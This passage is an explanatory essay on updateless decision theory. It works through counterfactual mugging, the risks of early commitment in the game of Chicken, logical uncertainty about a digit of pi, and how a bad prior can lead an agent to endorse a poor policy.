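Suppose the agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella when it rains. Its choice doesn't affect how dry days turn out, so only the rainy days matter to the comparison, and a UDT agent takes the umbrella just as an updating agent would. In counterfactual mugging, however, paying on heads raises the reward on tails from $0 to $100, so the tails case affects the decision. Demski and colleagues conclude that a UDT agent behaves as if it had updated unless it sees a good reason not to.

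This lets the defender answer the charge that a UDT agent must avoid information. An agent has to avoid information only if it can't help acting on what it learns, and a UDT agent can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted.

### What committing early can cost

The earlier self may not have known enough to say what it wanted. An agent that follows its prior can respond to later discoveries only in ways the prior already allowed for, and the earlier self may never have imagined some of those discoveries. The agent also can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

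The danger is easiest to see in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Suppose that a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, a driver who swerves gets 0, and both get −20 if they crash. One driver is thinking of committing to go straight before she learns anything about the other. If she thinks he will swerve with probability y, committing is worth:

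10y − 20 × (1 − y) = 30y − 20

In a game of chicken, a driver gains by committing to go straight if she thinks the other driver is more than two-thirds likely to swerve. At 90%, committing has an expected value of 7 for her. If she waits to see what he does, he may go straight because he expects her to swerve, and she will get 0. So she commits, but if he also thinks she is 90% likely to swerve and reasons the same way, they crash and each gets −20. Each driver's policy was optimal given that driver's beliefs, but each could have avoided the crash by finding out more.

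Each driver also has a reason to stop thinking early. If one driver works out that the other has probably committed already, her best response is to swerve. If she had committed before working that out, the other driver might have swerved instead. In such a race, the driver who decides with less information has the advantage, as long as the other hasn't done the same.

Relying on a prior is also difficult when the uncertainty is computational. Omega could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, counting even as heads and odd as tails. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may think the two are equally likely, so it would commit to paying. If it calculates the digit first, finds that it is even and updates, it will refuse. Paying is harder to defend here than with a coin, because an even digit could never have been odd. A defender of paying can still reply that about half the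 digits in such games will be odd, so agents that pay will do better over many games.

That defence requires a sensible prior, and Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's first prices may not provide one. If the first price for "the digit is even" happens to be 50 cents, paying is worth $45. If it is 99 cents, paying is worth −$8.90 and the agent refuses.

An agent with a bad enough prior can endorse almost any policy. For example, an agent might expect every pattern to break, so that each sunrise makes it more certain that the sun won't rise tomorrow. If offered a modification that would make it expect patterns to continue, it would predict worse results and decline. Its policy could be optimal by its own beliefs and reflectively endorsed, even though its predictions about the sunrise are wrong every day.

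An agent can compromise by updating on some kinds of information and not on others. In the game with pi, it could study enough digits to learn that about half are odd, and then commit to paying before it calculates the trillionth. It would then have a reasonable prior and still get the benefit of the commitment. But it must know in advance which calculations are safe. In Chicken, an agent that merely thinks about the other driver's incentives may learn that he won't swerve.
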